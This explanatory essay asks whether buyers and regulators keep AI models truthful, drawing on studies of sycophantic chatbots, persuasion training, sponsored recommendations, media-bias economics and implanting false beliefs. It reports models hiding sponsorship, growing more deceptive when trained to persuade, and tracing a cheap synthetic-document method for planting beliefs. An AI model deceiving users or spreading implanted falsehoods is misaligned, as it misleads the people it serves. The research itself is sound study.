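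Users don't always notice when a chatbot's agreement hurts their results, even when they can measure those results. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 students new to machine learning to repair faulty programs that train simple prediction models. Each student worked with two chatbots, one that endorsed their misconceptions and one that corrected them. The students did significantly worse with the sycophantic chatbot, but they rated the two equally helpful and reliable, and 71% said they noticed no difference. The study is small, and Bo and colleagues designed the chatbots to differ as much as possible when a student was wrong. Still, the students could see their performance scores and apparently didn't connect their poor results with the advice. A business that runs the same task hundreds of times on two competing agents is better placed to make that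 connection.

### Persuasion

Some customers want a model to change other people's minds. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) tested what happens when developers train models to do this. Two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles.

For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini but with different life stories, read both messages, commented on them and chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model to produce messages like the winning one. In a second version of the training, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the audience's comments. They told the models to stay truthful throughout. The trained model then competed against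 the original model on new material, and GPT-4o compared each message with its source and flagged falsehoods.

These are the results for text feedback. A model that was no more persuasive than before would win 50% of its contests.

| Task | Model | Contests won after training | Messages flagged as false or misleading, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
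| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |

Training usually made the models both more persuasive and less truthful. El and Zou's best-known figures include a 6.3% rise in sales alongside a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two come from different training methods. The 14.0% is a relative increase, from 2.3% to 2.6%, or only about three more misleading pitches in a thousand. Even that increase is uncertain, because GPT-4o checked the pitches three times and in two of those rounds flagged the same share before and after training.

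El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar facts instead of life stories. Misleading sales pitches again became more common, and for Llama with text feedback the increase was larger, from 2.4% to 3.6%. Election disinformation did not increase on average. The effect seems real for sales, but it depends a good deal on the audience.

Real people also preferred the trained Llama model's sales pitches, choosing them 56.2% of the time. But falsehoods can't explain most of the model's success. Even if every pitch that GPT-4o flagged had won its contest, those wins would account for only about 1.3 of the 5.9 percentage points that Llama gained with the simulated audience. The models mostly became better at writing pitches, and the false claims were a by-product. A seller could probably screen them out and keep most of the gain.

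Nobody in the simulation had a reason to do so, because the customers saw only the pitches and never received a product they could return. El and Zou point out that real users know other things about the world and can penalize fabrication. The same problem could still affect agents whose work is hard to check. If a developer trains an agent on which of two market forecasts clients prefer to read, the agent may learn to write convincing forecasts instead of accurate ones. Training on software tests leaves much less room for this.

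### Recommendations that sponsors pay for

Advertising gives a model's owner a reason to favour someone other than the user. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied how models handle this conflict. In most of their tests, a model played the assistant of a flight-booking company that earned commission from certain airlines. Its system prompt suggested giving those airlines priority but did not strictly require it, so the model had some freedom to put the customer first. The researchers set up the conflict themselves, and no airline paid for anything.

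In the simplest test, the model had to recommend either a cheap flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. Of 23 models, 18 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. In another test, the customer asked to book a particular unsponsored flight, and Wu and colleagues recorded whether the model mentioned a sponsored alternative and whether it disclosed the sponsorship.

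| Model | Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | Hid the sponsorship when it brought up a sponsored flight |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% | 37% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% | 69% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% | 89% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 70% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 28% | 98% |

Wu and colleagues found no false statements about prices, flight times or stops, but the models misled people in other ways. When Grok 4.1 Fast brought up a sponsored flight, it described it more favourably than the one the customer had asked for 96% of the time, while Claude 4.5 Opus almost never did. These answers would mostly pass Evans and colleagues' narrow standard of truthfulness but fail their broad one. In a different test, GPT-5.1 recommended a sponsored predatory lender to a user who needed money 71% of the time.

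Most models favored the customer more when the prompt told them to consider only the customer's interests, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors may behave differently.

The experiment shows what models will do when an owner asks them to favour sponsors, but not how often owners will ask. ChatGPT's advertising still brings in much less than its business customers do, and a company can limit advertising to some price tiers. However, asking takes only a few sentences in a system prompt.

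Customers can partly protect themselves by checking results. A company whose AI travel agent books flights at twice the going rate will notice the overspending in its accounts. If the agent favors sponsored flights that cost only 4% more, the accounts will look normal unless someone compares fares on the same day. A sensible owner of the agent would therefore keep the bias small.

### Agents hired to sell

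Checking results works against truthfulness when the customer wants the agent to deceive someone else. In one of El and Zou's examples, a trained model claimed that a protective watch case was made of soft silicone, which the product description did not mention. Suppose a shop makes $8 on each case and an honest agent sells 100 of them. An agent that invents the silicone claim sells 106, which earns the shop another $48. Each buyer who discovers the truth and returns the case costs the shop $12 in lost profit and postage. The lie is profitable as long as fewer than four of the 106 buyers return the case, and in that situation, measuring the agent's results more accurately only makes the profit from lying clearer to the shop.

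The shop still needs the agent to know the truth. An agent that believed its own sales pitch might order the wrong stock or give the wrong answer to a customer with a silicone allergy, who could then sue. The shop also wants honest reports of what the agent sold and promised. So the ideal agent for a dishonest shop has accurate beliefs, tells the shop the truth and lies to everyone else. Developers may find this combination hard to produce. Anthropic's research on cheating suggests that bad behavior learned in one setting can spread to others, so an agent trained to deceive customers might also deceive the shop.

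The law also makes lying more expensive. In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive sales practices, and a shop that expects a fine stands to lose more than the money from a few returns. Developers can also refuse to help, but El and Zou found that they do so selectively. OpenAI's service for customizing models rejected their election training, but they found no comparable restriction on training models to sell.

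El and Zou expect people to send AI assistants to shop for them, and warn that sellers will then train their own agents to persuade those assistants. But the owner of a shopping agent is paying for good purchases. That agent could look up the manufacturer's specification in seconds, find no mention of silicone and buy from another shop. It would have more trouble checking a claim that no document can settle, such as that the case looks expensive.

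## The case that buyers leave most distortion alone

Buyers might care about accuracy and still do nothing about most of the falsehoods that governments and owners want models to repeat. A payroll department won't switch models because one gives the wrong answer about who shelled a town in 1987, since that answer doesn't affect payroll. A third position is that the market keeps models accurate only where errors show up in customers' results. On other subjects, according to this view, a model's answers depend on whoever else can reward or punish the company that makes it, such as a regulator, an advertiser or an owner.

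A company may have little revenue at stake. If only 0.01% of its $10 billion revenue comes from tasks that involve the shelling, a false account puts about $1 million of that revenue at risk. A government that controls access to a large market can easily threaten a larger loss.

### A missing function and a disputed death toll

Suppose a coding agent writes a program that calls `load_excel` from pandas, a popular Python library for handling tables. The function is actually named `read_excel`, so Python stops at that line and prints an error naming the missing function. The agent usually reads the message, looks up the right name and carries on, so the customer may lose only a few seconds. The customer can see that the call failed without knowing the right name, and nobody has a political interest in which name is correct.

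Suppose the official death toll from the 1987 shelling is 200, while independent investigators put it at 3,000. A model that treats the official figure as correct can write software, reconcile invoices and book flights for years without using it. A textbook writer might ask for the figure, but no error message will appear if it is wrong. A writer who checks it will find two conflicting sources and have to decide which to trust.

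Many claims fall in between. Staff may notice a wrong pension rate within a month, and a bad harvest forecast becomes obvious in the autumn. Buyers can enforce accuracy on such claims if they discover an error soon enough and can trace it to the model.

A 1983 policy of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, draws on a similar idea. Under the policy, which Sayyed (2026) cites in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, the FTC looks closely before bringing a deception case over a product that is cheap, often bought and easy to evaluate, because the market already gives sellers of such products a reason to be honest. Sayyed, a former head of policy planning at the agency, thinks many AI services are cheap and closely compared, but accepts that some answers are harder to evaluate than others.

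### Reputation and later feedback

Economists have studied the same problem in newspapers. In *Media Bias and Reputation*, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro (2006) argue that a news outlet may slant its reports even when its customers want only the truth, because customers can't see its quality directly and judge it partly by whether its reports sound plausible. A report that contradicts what customers already believe looks like a mistake to them, so an outlet that wants to seem reliable is tempted to tell them what they expect.

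In a simplified example with invented numbers, customers think there is a 70% chance that the rebels shelled the town and a 30% chance that the army did. They also think an outlet is equally likely to be excellent (always right) or mediocre (right 80% of the time). A customer who reasons correctly will raise their estimate of the chance that the outlet is excellent from 50% to 53% if it blames the rebels, and lower it to 44% if it blames the army. If a mediocre outlet finds evidence against the army, it should think the army is 63% likely to be responsible, after allowing for its own error rate. But it will look better to customers if it blames the rebels.

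Outlets have more reason to report their evidence when customers may later learn the truth. Suppose the army's archives open and prove that the army did it. Customers will then know that an outlet that blamed the rebels is mediocre, and will think an outlet that blamed the army is 56% likely to be excellent. With these numbers, and if customers take reports at face value, the mediocre outlet is better off reporting its evidence only if customers have at least a 38% chance of eventually learning the truth. Gentzkow and Shapiro therefore expect less slant in weather forecasts and sports reports than in coverage of a foreign war.

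In their analysis, competition helps when outlets have independent owners, because one outlet's report can expose another's error. This applies only partly to AI models. Rival models have different owners, but, as Matthews pointed out, developers train them on much the same text, so they may make the same error, and a customer may take their agreement as confirmation. The point about feedback applies better. A developer that wants its model to seem reliable has to get function names right, but on the death toll it may do better by matching what users expect. User ratings made GPT-4o more sycophantic, which suggests that developers do face this incentive.

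### Readers who prefer a slant

*The Market for News* (Mullainathan and Shleifer, 2005) assumes that many readers like to see their beliefs confirmed. In its example, US unemployment rises from 6.1% to 6.3%. One newspaper could report this under the headline "Recession Fears Grow", with a picture of a queue for unemployment benefits, and another under "Turnaround in Sight", with a picture of a smiling market strategist. Neither story contains a false statement, so both would meet the narrow standard of truthfulness that Evans and colleagues proposed, but they would leave readers with opposite impressions.

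In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, a newspaper receives data *d*, adds a slant *s* and prints *n* = *d* + *s*. Readers dislike slant, because it takes effort to work out what really happened, but they also dislike news that differs from their belief *b*. Their total displeasure is

*c* × *s*² + *k* × (*n* − *b*)²

where *c* measures their dislike of slant and *k* their wish for confirmation. If all readers share the same belief, the newspaper pleases them most by choosing

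*s* = (*b* − *d*) × *k* / (*c* + *k*)

If the evidence points to 3,000 deaths, readers believe there were 200, and *c* equals *k*, the newspaper will print 1,600. If readers want only information, *k* is zero and the newspaper doesn't slant its report, even when it is the only one available.

Competition does little to reduce slant. If readers share a belief, a second newspaper will slant its stories the same way, and the two will compete on price. If readers disagree, the newspapers move apart to serve opposite camps and generally slant more than a single newspaper would. A conscientious reader who buys both benefits, because the slants tend to cancel out. Mullainathan and Shleifer conclude that differences among readers improve accuracy more than competition does.

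A business that buys an agent to reconcile invoices is much like the reader who wants only information. Someone asking a chatbot about their own country's history may be more like the reader who wants confirmation. If nearly everyone in the country believes the official death toll, companies have a reason to shade their answers toward it even if no law requires it. Conscientious users are also worse off with chatbots than with newspapers. A newspaper prints the same story for every reader, but a chatbot can adapt its answer to each user, as in Egorov and Sonin's analysis of political advice. Even someone who consults three chatbots may therefore get answers that all match their existing opinion.

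### The price of silence

Unlike these models, *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand* (Besley and Prat, 2006) includes a government, and it studies when that government can pay the press to suppress bad news. Suppose that *n* outlets all have proof of a scandal, and that the story's audience is worth *a* in revenue. If every outlet publishes, they share that revenue, but if only one does, it keeps all of it. Each outlet will therefore demand *a* for its silence, so the government has to pay *na* to suppress the story.

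The government may also have difficulty getting benefits to the outlets. Let τ be what it spends to deliver one dollar's worth of benefit, which is higher where laws or independent owners make this harder. Silencing the whole press then costs *n* × τ × *a*, and the government will pay only if staying in power is worth at least that much. If staying in power is worth $600 million, the story is worth $50 million and τ is 2, the government can afford to silence six outlets but not seven.

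Competition helps here if there are many outlets, if they are independent of the government, and if they earn enough from their audiences that the government would have to pay a lot to silence them. Besley and Prat compared 88 countries and found that heads of government had held office for an average of 12.4 years where the state owned at least 30% of the leading newspapers' market, and 5.2 years elsewhere. They caution that this does not establish cause. They also describe Peru under Alberto Fujimori, whose intelligence chief kept careful records of his bribes and paid the media about a hundred times as much as he paid judges and politicians.

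AI companies may be easier to influence than newspapers. Entry is very expensive, so few companies build the most capable models and *n* is small. Some also have other business that a government can help or harm, which keeps τ low. Besley and Prat give the example of the Fiat group, which controlled two of Italy's top three national newspapers and could benefit from limits on car imports from Asia. Cloud computing contracts could give a government similar influence over an AI company.

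Above all, *a* is small for most political falsehoods. A newspaper sells more copies when it breaks a scandal, but an AI company wins no extra payroll work when its model gives the true death toll. A government that can license models may also not have to pay anyone, since it can bind every company with a single rule.

Open-weight models make silence harder to enforce because people can download and keep them. In Besley and Prat's analysis, a single outlet that refuses to stay silent is enough to inform every voter. But news of a scandal spreads from person to person, while someone who uses only a curated chatbot never sees other models' answers. Besley and Prat also assume that outlets can hide news but can't invent it, whereas a company can train its model to do both.

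### China's rules for public chatbots

China has regulated chatbots since August 2023 under its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. Companies must uphold "core socialist values" and prevent their models from producing content that incites subversion of state power or undermines national unity. The same measures require them to make output more accurate and reliable. Before offering a service that could influence public opinion, a company must complete a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities.

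Under a 2024 Chinese technical standard, companies should test that their models refuse at least 95% of the questions on a forbidden list and no more than 5% of those on a permitted list. The permitted list has to cover China's political system and history, so a company can't pass with a model that refuses to discuss these subjects and needs one that gives answers the authorities will accept.

The measures exempt organisations that develop or use models without offering them to the public in China. A factory can therefore run an internal agent without meeting the content rules for chatbots. This is roughly what we would expect if the government cares about what citizens read and the factory cares about whether its machines work. However, researchers have found effects of censorship in released Chinese models too.

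### US purchasing rules and the FTC's proposal

The US government influences models as a customer. In July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which bars federal agencies from buying models that "sacrifice truthfulness and accuracy to ideological agendas" (quoted in Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy*, 2026). Models that agencies buy should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. They should also be ideologically neutral, and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology to exclude. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to put these principles into contracts and ask vendors for basic documentation.

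The FTC's draft *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (July 2026) would apply to companies whether or not they sell to the government. It relies on Section 5 of the FTC Act, the ban on deceptive practices that also covers dishonest sales agents. The FTC reasons that AI companies have led customers to expect models that aim for accurate answers, so a company that secretly steers its model toward some other goal may be deceiving them. The company's motive would not matter. Ordinary mistakes would not count as deception, but misrepresenting how often the model makes them could.

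A company could avoid liability by telling customers what its model aims to do, but the law firm Arnold & Porter warns that a sentence buried in the terms of service may not be enough. *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*, an analysis by the law firm Steptoe, advises companies to consider whether their disclosures explain when a model puts other objectives ahead of accuracy. This reasoning would seem to apply to the hotel owner whose model describes noisy rooms as quiet, even though the FTC's draft concentrates on ideology.

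The draft also says that obeying a state law is no excuse for secret steering, and that federal law may override state laws that require such steering. Its main example is Colorado's AI law, which can make developers liable for discriminatory outcomes when customers use their products. Sayyed replies that a company could satisfy both governments by adjusting its model as Colorado requires and telling customers about the change.

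The FTC voted 2–0 to seek comments, which were due by July 31. It did not say whether or when it would issue a final policy statement, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026). Even a final statement would explain how the agency interprets existing law and would not itself be binding.

### Whether such rules protect truth

Rules like these could protect truth because customers can't punish a distortion they never notice, while a regulator can investigate on their behalf and penalize it. China's government can also point to its ban on false and harmful information, which would cover dangerous medical rumours as well as political dissent.

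The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, supports the FTC's draft in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026) and asks the agency to go further. FDD worries about foreign governments that fill the internet with material for models to learn from or retrieve. Its study found that American models draw too heavily on state-aligned media when they answer questions about international conflicts, partly because such outlets publish a lot and are free to read. FDD also cites an experiment in which researchers tampered with a dataset. AI systems reached false conclusions in about half of 450 trials and detected the tampering in only 6%.

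FDD wants companies to label answers that rely heavily on an adversary's state media. It also says federal agencies can't currently inspect the training data behind the models they buy. If so, the purchasing rules depend heavily on what vendors choose to reveal.

The main objection is that a government that can punish falsehoods also decides what is false. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, write that "the government may not install itself as the arbiter of truth". The objection is stronger for China, where the state judges claims about its own conduct and can keep a chatbot off the market.

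Another objection is that the FTC might make models less accurate. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center, which represents low-income clients, argues that the FTC treats any attempt to remove discrimination from a model as a loss of accuracy, and that more than a decade of research contradicts this. If a lending model wrongly rates some groups as bad risks, correcting the error makes the model both fairer and more accurate, but a company might leave the error alone to avoid an investigation.

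Sayyed supports telling customers about hidden objectives but thinks the draft applies the principle selectively. Its examples mostly concern left-wing aims, and it exempts some safety refusals, even though these also steer a model away from what the user asked for. He notes that its main evidence that companies secretly train models to distort facts is a single news story about an employee's remarks. He would limit the policy to verifiable claims, such as whether a model consulted the sources it named. He argues that contested historical questions have no single best answer for the FTC to use as a standard.

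A policy limited in this way would leave the disputed death toll alone, as buyers do. Covering it would require an official figure, and the government might choose the wrong one. Disclosure avoids some of this difficulty because no regulator has to decide how many people died. If a company has to say that its answers about the shelling follow government guidance, readers know to look elsewhere.

The American rules allow for disclosure, so they threaten truth less than the Chinese ones. But their key terms are vague, and Arnold & Porter thinks any perceived bias could lead to an FTC inquiry. A company may find it cheaper to adjust a few answers to suit whoever is in office than to defend them, and its business customers would probably not object.

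### Forecasting and policy analysis

The best reply is that agents are taking on work in which contested facts matter. Suppose an aid organisation asks an agent how many hospital beds it would need if the war resumed, and the agent bases its estimate on the 1987 shelling. If three people were wounded for each one killed, the official toll implies 600 wounded and the investigators' toll implies 9,000. Relying on the official figure could leave thousands of people without treatment. As agents do more of this work, a larger share of a company's revenue depends on getting such facts right.

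But paying for the work does not guarantee useful feedback. The aid organisation will discover the error only if the war resumes. An insurer that needs many forecasts gets more feedback. Suppose there is a 20% chance of fighting in each of many districts over the next year, but the agent forecasts 10% because it relies on the official history. If the insurer scores each forecast by its squared error, it would need about 500 forecasts to distinguish this agent from an accurate one by the usual statistical standard, and more if fighting tends to break out in several districts at once, as it often does. A large insurer might collect that many results, but a ministry that commissions one report on the region will not.

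Some buyers of policy analysis also want a particular conclusion. A ministry that has blamed the rebels for decades may prefer a report that agrees, so a company selling an accurate agent could lose the contract. The growth of this work also gives companies little reason to avoid output-level distortions, because they can confine them to a public chatbot.

The reply is therefore strongest against belief-level distortions, which can affect the analysis itself. It would be even stronger if a false belief about 1987 also damaged the model's judgement on subjects that buyers test every day.

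## What an implanted false belief does to the rest of a model

To test whether a false belief spreads, researchers can implant one in a model and compare the altered model with the original. They have done this mostly for safety research, for example to see how a model behaves when it wrongly believes that nobody is testing it. These experiments also test the commercial argument's premise that a falsehood about one subject causes errors on others.

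### Prompts, direct edits and synthetic documents

The simplest way to give a model a false claim is to put it in the system prompt. This doesn't change the model's parameters, the numbers that store what it learned in training, so the claim in the prompt conflicts with what the model has learned.

Direct editing changes a model's parameters at a chosen point. Some layers of a model work roughly like a lookup table, in which the internal pattern for "the capital of France" leads to "Paris". An editing method such as AlphaEdit changes the table so that the same pattern leads to "Rome". This suits short facts better than stories. To implant a false history of a war, the editor has to break its dates, witnesses and causes into single sentences, each with one subject and one object to replace.

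Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) changes the parameters through further training instead, without looking for the place where the model stores a fact. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used this procedure:

1. They wrote a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, with background, reasons and consequences.
2. Another language model listed kinds of documents that might exist in that world, such as news articles and textbooks, thought of ideas for each kind, wrote the documents and revised them once.
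3. They put a short marker at the top of each of 40,000 such documents and mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages.
4. They trained the model to predict this text word by word, much as in its original training, but did not train it to produce the marker.

Without the marker and the web pages, the model learns that nearly all text is about the implanted subject, so it brings up the claim everywhere.

The SDF documents for one claim came to about 20 million tokens and cost about $80 to generate, or $16 with a cheaper model, not counting training. A claim usually began to take hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents. A company with billions of dollars in revenue can easily afford SDF, so the only drawback that could matter is damage to the model.

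### Twenty-four false facts

Slocum and colleagues implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. They sorted the facts by how plausible a model would find them.

| Class | Example of an implanted claim | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
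| Event before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join LIV Golf in 2022 | Some of the training data |
| Event after the cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |

The researchers compared SDF with AlphaEdit and with the most effective of 20 system prompts that Claude had written to be as convincing as possible. The first set of tests checked whether the model used the claim without a reminder. One model, for instance, had learned that cakes bake at 450°F, although the usual temperature is 350°F. They asked it to write software for a smart oven, to explain safety rules in commercial bakeries, and to estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, a cost that depends on how hot the ovens run.

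The researchers then challenged the model in three ways. They told it that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, asked it to find the errors in a text containing the implanted claim, and had a second model argue against the claim over four turns of conversation.

The last tests used probes, which are simple statistical classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether it represents a statement as true. The researchers trained ordinary probes on general knowledge. They also trained stricter probes to find any consistent difference between implanted truths and falsehoods, using a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, in which they had implanted 20 of each.

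| Method | Use in related tasks | Resistance to challenge | Internal representation |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Usually used | Often abandoned | Looks true to ordinary probes, but not to stricter ones |
| Direct edit | Seldom used | Poor | Poor |
| SDF | Usually used, less so for egregious claims | Usually kept, except for some egregious claims | Looks true to ordinary probes; only the most plausible events also get past the stricter ones |

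Models trained with SDF often defended the implanted claims in the debates, citing details from the invented world. Slocum and colleagues also implanted six of the claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers, and had it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. Longer reasoning had almost no effect on its belief in the claims, and it reversed its position partway through in at most 10% of cases. In one answer it described baking at 350°F as common advice but still recommended 450°F.

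The stricter probes missed all the implanted events from after the cutoff and three of the five from before it. The later events are a weak test, because even the untrained model often treated the false version as plausible. The earlier events are closer to political falsehoods, such as a claim that rebels shelled a town in 1987. That claim contradicts some newspapers and archives but no law of physics, so SDF could probably implant it fairly deeply.

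### Why some claims stay brittle

The model that had learned the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems. But when the researchers showed it a text that stated the law and asked what was wrong, it correctly identified the law as false. The training had apparently added a new belief without removing the old one, and the wording of the question determined which one the model used.

A likely explanation is that a lot of other knowledge depends on basic facts. Under an inverse cube law, planets would not keep stable orbits, so the documents must explain why the Earth still goes round the Sun. No matter how many consequences the documents cover, the model has learned others that point to the true law. By contrast, very little depends on whether a golfer joined a particular tour.

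Other results from the same experiments fit this explanation. Slocum and colleagues measured the probability the original model assigned to each false claim relative to the true one. This measure accounted for nearly 60% of the variation in how well the claims were implanted on most of their tests. Egregious claims also needed more varied documents. Belief in one of them fell from 80% to 50% when the researchers repeated 2,000 documents instead of using 40,000 different ones.

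The researchers put a notice on every document warning that someone had inserted it to make models believe something false. The model could identify these documents as untrustworthy when asked, but it still came to believe their claims unless those claims were egregious.

So the connections between a model's beliefs protect some truths, but mainly the ones that governments and owners have least reason to distort, such as how gravity works.

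### Spread to other beliefs

A falsehood can survive every challenge without changing the model's other beliefs. To test this, Vella Zarb used SDF to implant three egregious claims in two smaller Llama models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters. A probe then rated how true each model took various statements to be, on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of these statements would be more likely if the implanted claim were true. For example, if astronomers had just discovered a new dwarf planet, schools would probably have updated their science lessons.

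| Implanted claim | Change in the claim itself, 3B | Change in related beliefs, 3B | Change in the claim itself, 8B | Change in related beliefs, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False baking instructions | +0.53 | +0.27 | +0.38 | −0.02 |
| A new dwarf planet | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.09 | −0.06 |
| Sums have different answers in different places | +0.21 | +0.10 | +0.54 | +0.16 |

In the 3B model, related beliefs moved in the expected direction every time, but some unrelated beliefs moved too. The 8B model mostly kept its unrelated beliefs, and its related beliefs rose for only one of the three claims. If larger models isolate falsehoods better, the commercial argument gets weaker as models improve. But two small models are too few to establish a trend, and each set of statements had only 20 items. The dwarf planet claim was also a poor test, because the 3B model rated it at 0.94 before any training.

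After training on a false claim, the probe also distinguished less sharply between true and false statements in general. Vella Zarb had it rate 40 plainly true or false statements, such as that Shakespeare wrote *The Hunger Games*. In the original 8B model, the average rating of the true statements was 0.88 higher than that of the false ones. Training on a false claim reduced this gap to between 0.67 and 0.78. Training on ordinary dialogue hardly changed the gap, but training on mathematics text lowered it to 0.75, so unfamiliar material may explain much of the fall.

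Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, found a similar effect with a different method. They asked models whether 24 real things and 24 invented ones were real, and measured the probability of the answer "real". The invented things included a mineral called orrenite and a river called the Ondari. The original model, Qwen3-8B, gave the invented things an average probability of 0.8%. In 25 versions of the model, each given one false belief using SDF, the average rose to 34.3%. The probability for real things stayed at about 95%, and the models still classed famous fictional places such as Hogwarts as fiction.

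This is the best evidence so far that a single falsehood can affect unrelated subjects. An agent that has become readier to accept unfamiliar names might pay a fraudulent invoice from a supplier that doesn't exist. But the researchers measured the model's first word, with its reasoning turned off, and an agent could look the supplier up. The models had also read 10,000 documents written as if something untrue were fact, which may teach a model to accept invented names in general. A version trained on many different facts, along with ordinary instructions, gave the invented things only 11.6%. If the extra material made the difference, a developer could avoid much of the harm while still implanting the falsehood.

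It now looks less likely that a model would learn to distrust a newspaper that contradicts the official account of the 1987 shelling. That would require the model to keep track of who said what during this kind of training, and it may do little of that. When Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to attribute the claims to famous institutions, to invented ones or to nobody, the models believed the claims about equally in each case. None of these studies directly tested trust in particular sources, though.

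Customers are more likely to notice the model bringing up the implanted subject unprompted. Slocum and colleagues trained one model on a false account of how Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, won approval. When they asked how regulators assess drugs for rare diseases, the model offered Relyvrio as an example. The marker and the web pages reduced this tendency but did not quite remove it.

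### Why benchmark scores stay flat

If implanted falsehoods damaged models in general, edited models should score lower on standard tests. Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?* after reversing two small models' answers about politicians' views. An edited model might answer, for example, that Kamala Harris opposes higher taxes on the wealthy. The models were Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and the views came from 2,178 recorded opinions of 261 American public figures.

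Ordinary edits produced unconvincing answers, in which the model stated the false opinion but gave no evidence for it or cited evidence against it. So Cao and colleagues edited each model twice. After the first edit, they asked the model to support the false opinion, and it made up speeches and news reports. In the second edit, they added the original claim together with this invented evidence. They used two editing methods. ROME overwrites a stored association, and FT-M retrains a single layer.

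The researchers tested the edited models on 500 questions from CommonsenseQA (everyday reasoning), 200 from GSM8K (school mathematics) and 500 from FEVER (checking factual claims), and averaged the scores over three edits. They also scored the models' answers about opinions they had not meant to change. An answer scored 2 if it gave the true opinion with consistent evidence, 1 if the evidence was missing or faulty, and 0 if it did not clearly give the true opinion. These are the results for Llama.

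| Test | Original | After ROME | After FT-M |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 74.6% | 74.7% | 74.3% |
| GSM8K | 84.0% | 84.0% | 82.7% |
| FEVER | 57.4% | 58.2% | 58.8% |
| The same politician's other opinions (0 to 2) | 1.73 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Other politicians' opinions on the same issue (0 to 2) | 1.74 | 1.46 | 0.27 |

Cao and colleagues conclude that the edits did not harm general reasoning, and the first three rows support them. The fourth row shows that the edits badly damaged knowledge close to the falsehood. For the average to fall to 0.29, at least 71% of the answers must have scored zero. A model edited to misstate Harris's view on taxes would usually also fail to give her true view on other issues, such as gay rights, and its mathematics scores would not reveal this.

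Like the insurer's overall success rate, a benchmark average can hide local harm, because few of its questions cover any one subject. Suppose a test has 10,000 questions, ten of them about a particular war, and the model used to answer nine of those ten correctly. If a false belief makes it get all ten wrong, its score falls by 0.09 percentage points. In a sample of 500 questions, one extra error lowers the score by 0.2 points, which is less than the half a point or so by which CommonsenseQA scores varied from edit to edit. A flat score is good evidence that the model can still reason, but very weak evidence of what it now believes about the war.

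Sutradhar and Roger found the same thing with a wider kind of harm. Their models scored as well as the original on GSM8K and on two broader tests of knowledge and reasoning, MMLU and GPQA, even when they had become much more likely to accept invented rivers and minerals as real.

Some models do lose general ability, but the falsehood itself may not be the cause. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026) describes the use of SDF at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for safety. After SDF, one open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, ended 2% to 10% of its replies in gibberish, apparently because it had partly unlearned when to stop. Another, Kimi K2.5, almost never did. Scores also fell on two benchmarks that the company ran after a reader asked about them.

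Højmark and Scheurer applied SDF after the models had learned to act as assistants, and in some experiments they left out the ordinary web pages. Another researcher replied that a different model, Nemotron 3 120B, lost nothing when SDF came before the assistant training, and that it still acted on the implanted information. A large AI company controls all of its models' training, so it could use that order.

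### Beliefs that a company can switch on

SDF changes a model for everyone who uses it. Sutradhar and Roger tried to produce beliefs as deep as SDF's that could be changed as easily as a prompt, by training one model to believe whatever appears in a special field of its system prompt. They wrote hundreds of documents about each of many false facts and trained the model on each document with the matching fact in the field. They also included true facts, empty fields and ordinary instructions, so that the model would behave normally when the field contained nothing relevant.

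The next test used false facts that the model had never trained on. The original Qwen3-8B acted on such a fact without mentioning the field in 9% of its answers to simple questions. Training on 100 facts raised this to 65%, and training on 10,000 raised it to 86%. On questions about causes and rough estimates, the model did nearly as well as one trained with SDF on that single fact, except for events after the cutoff.

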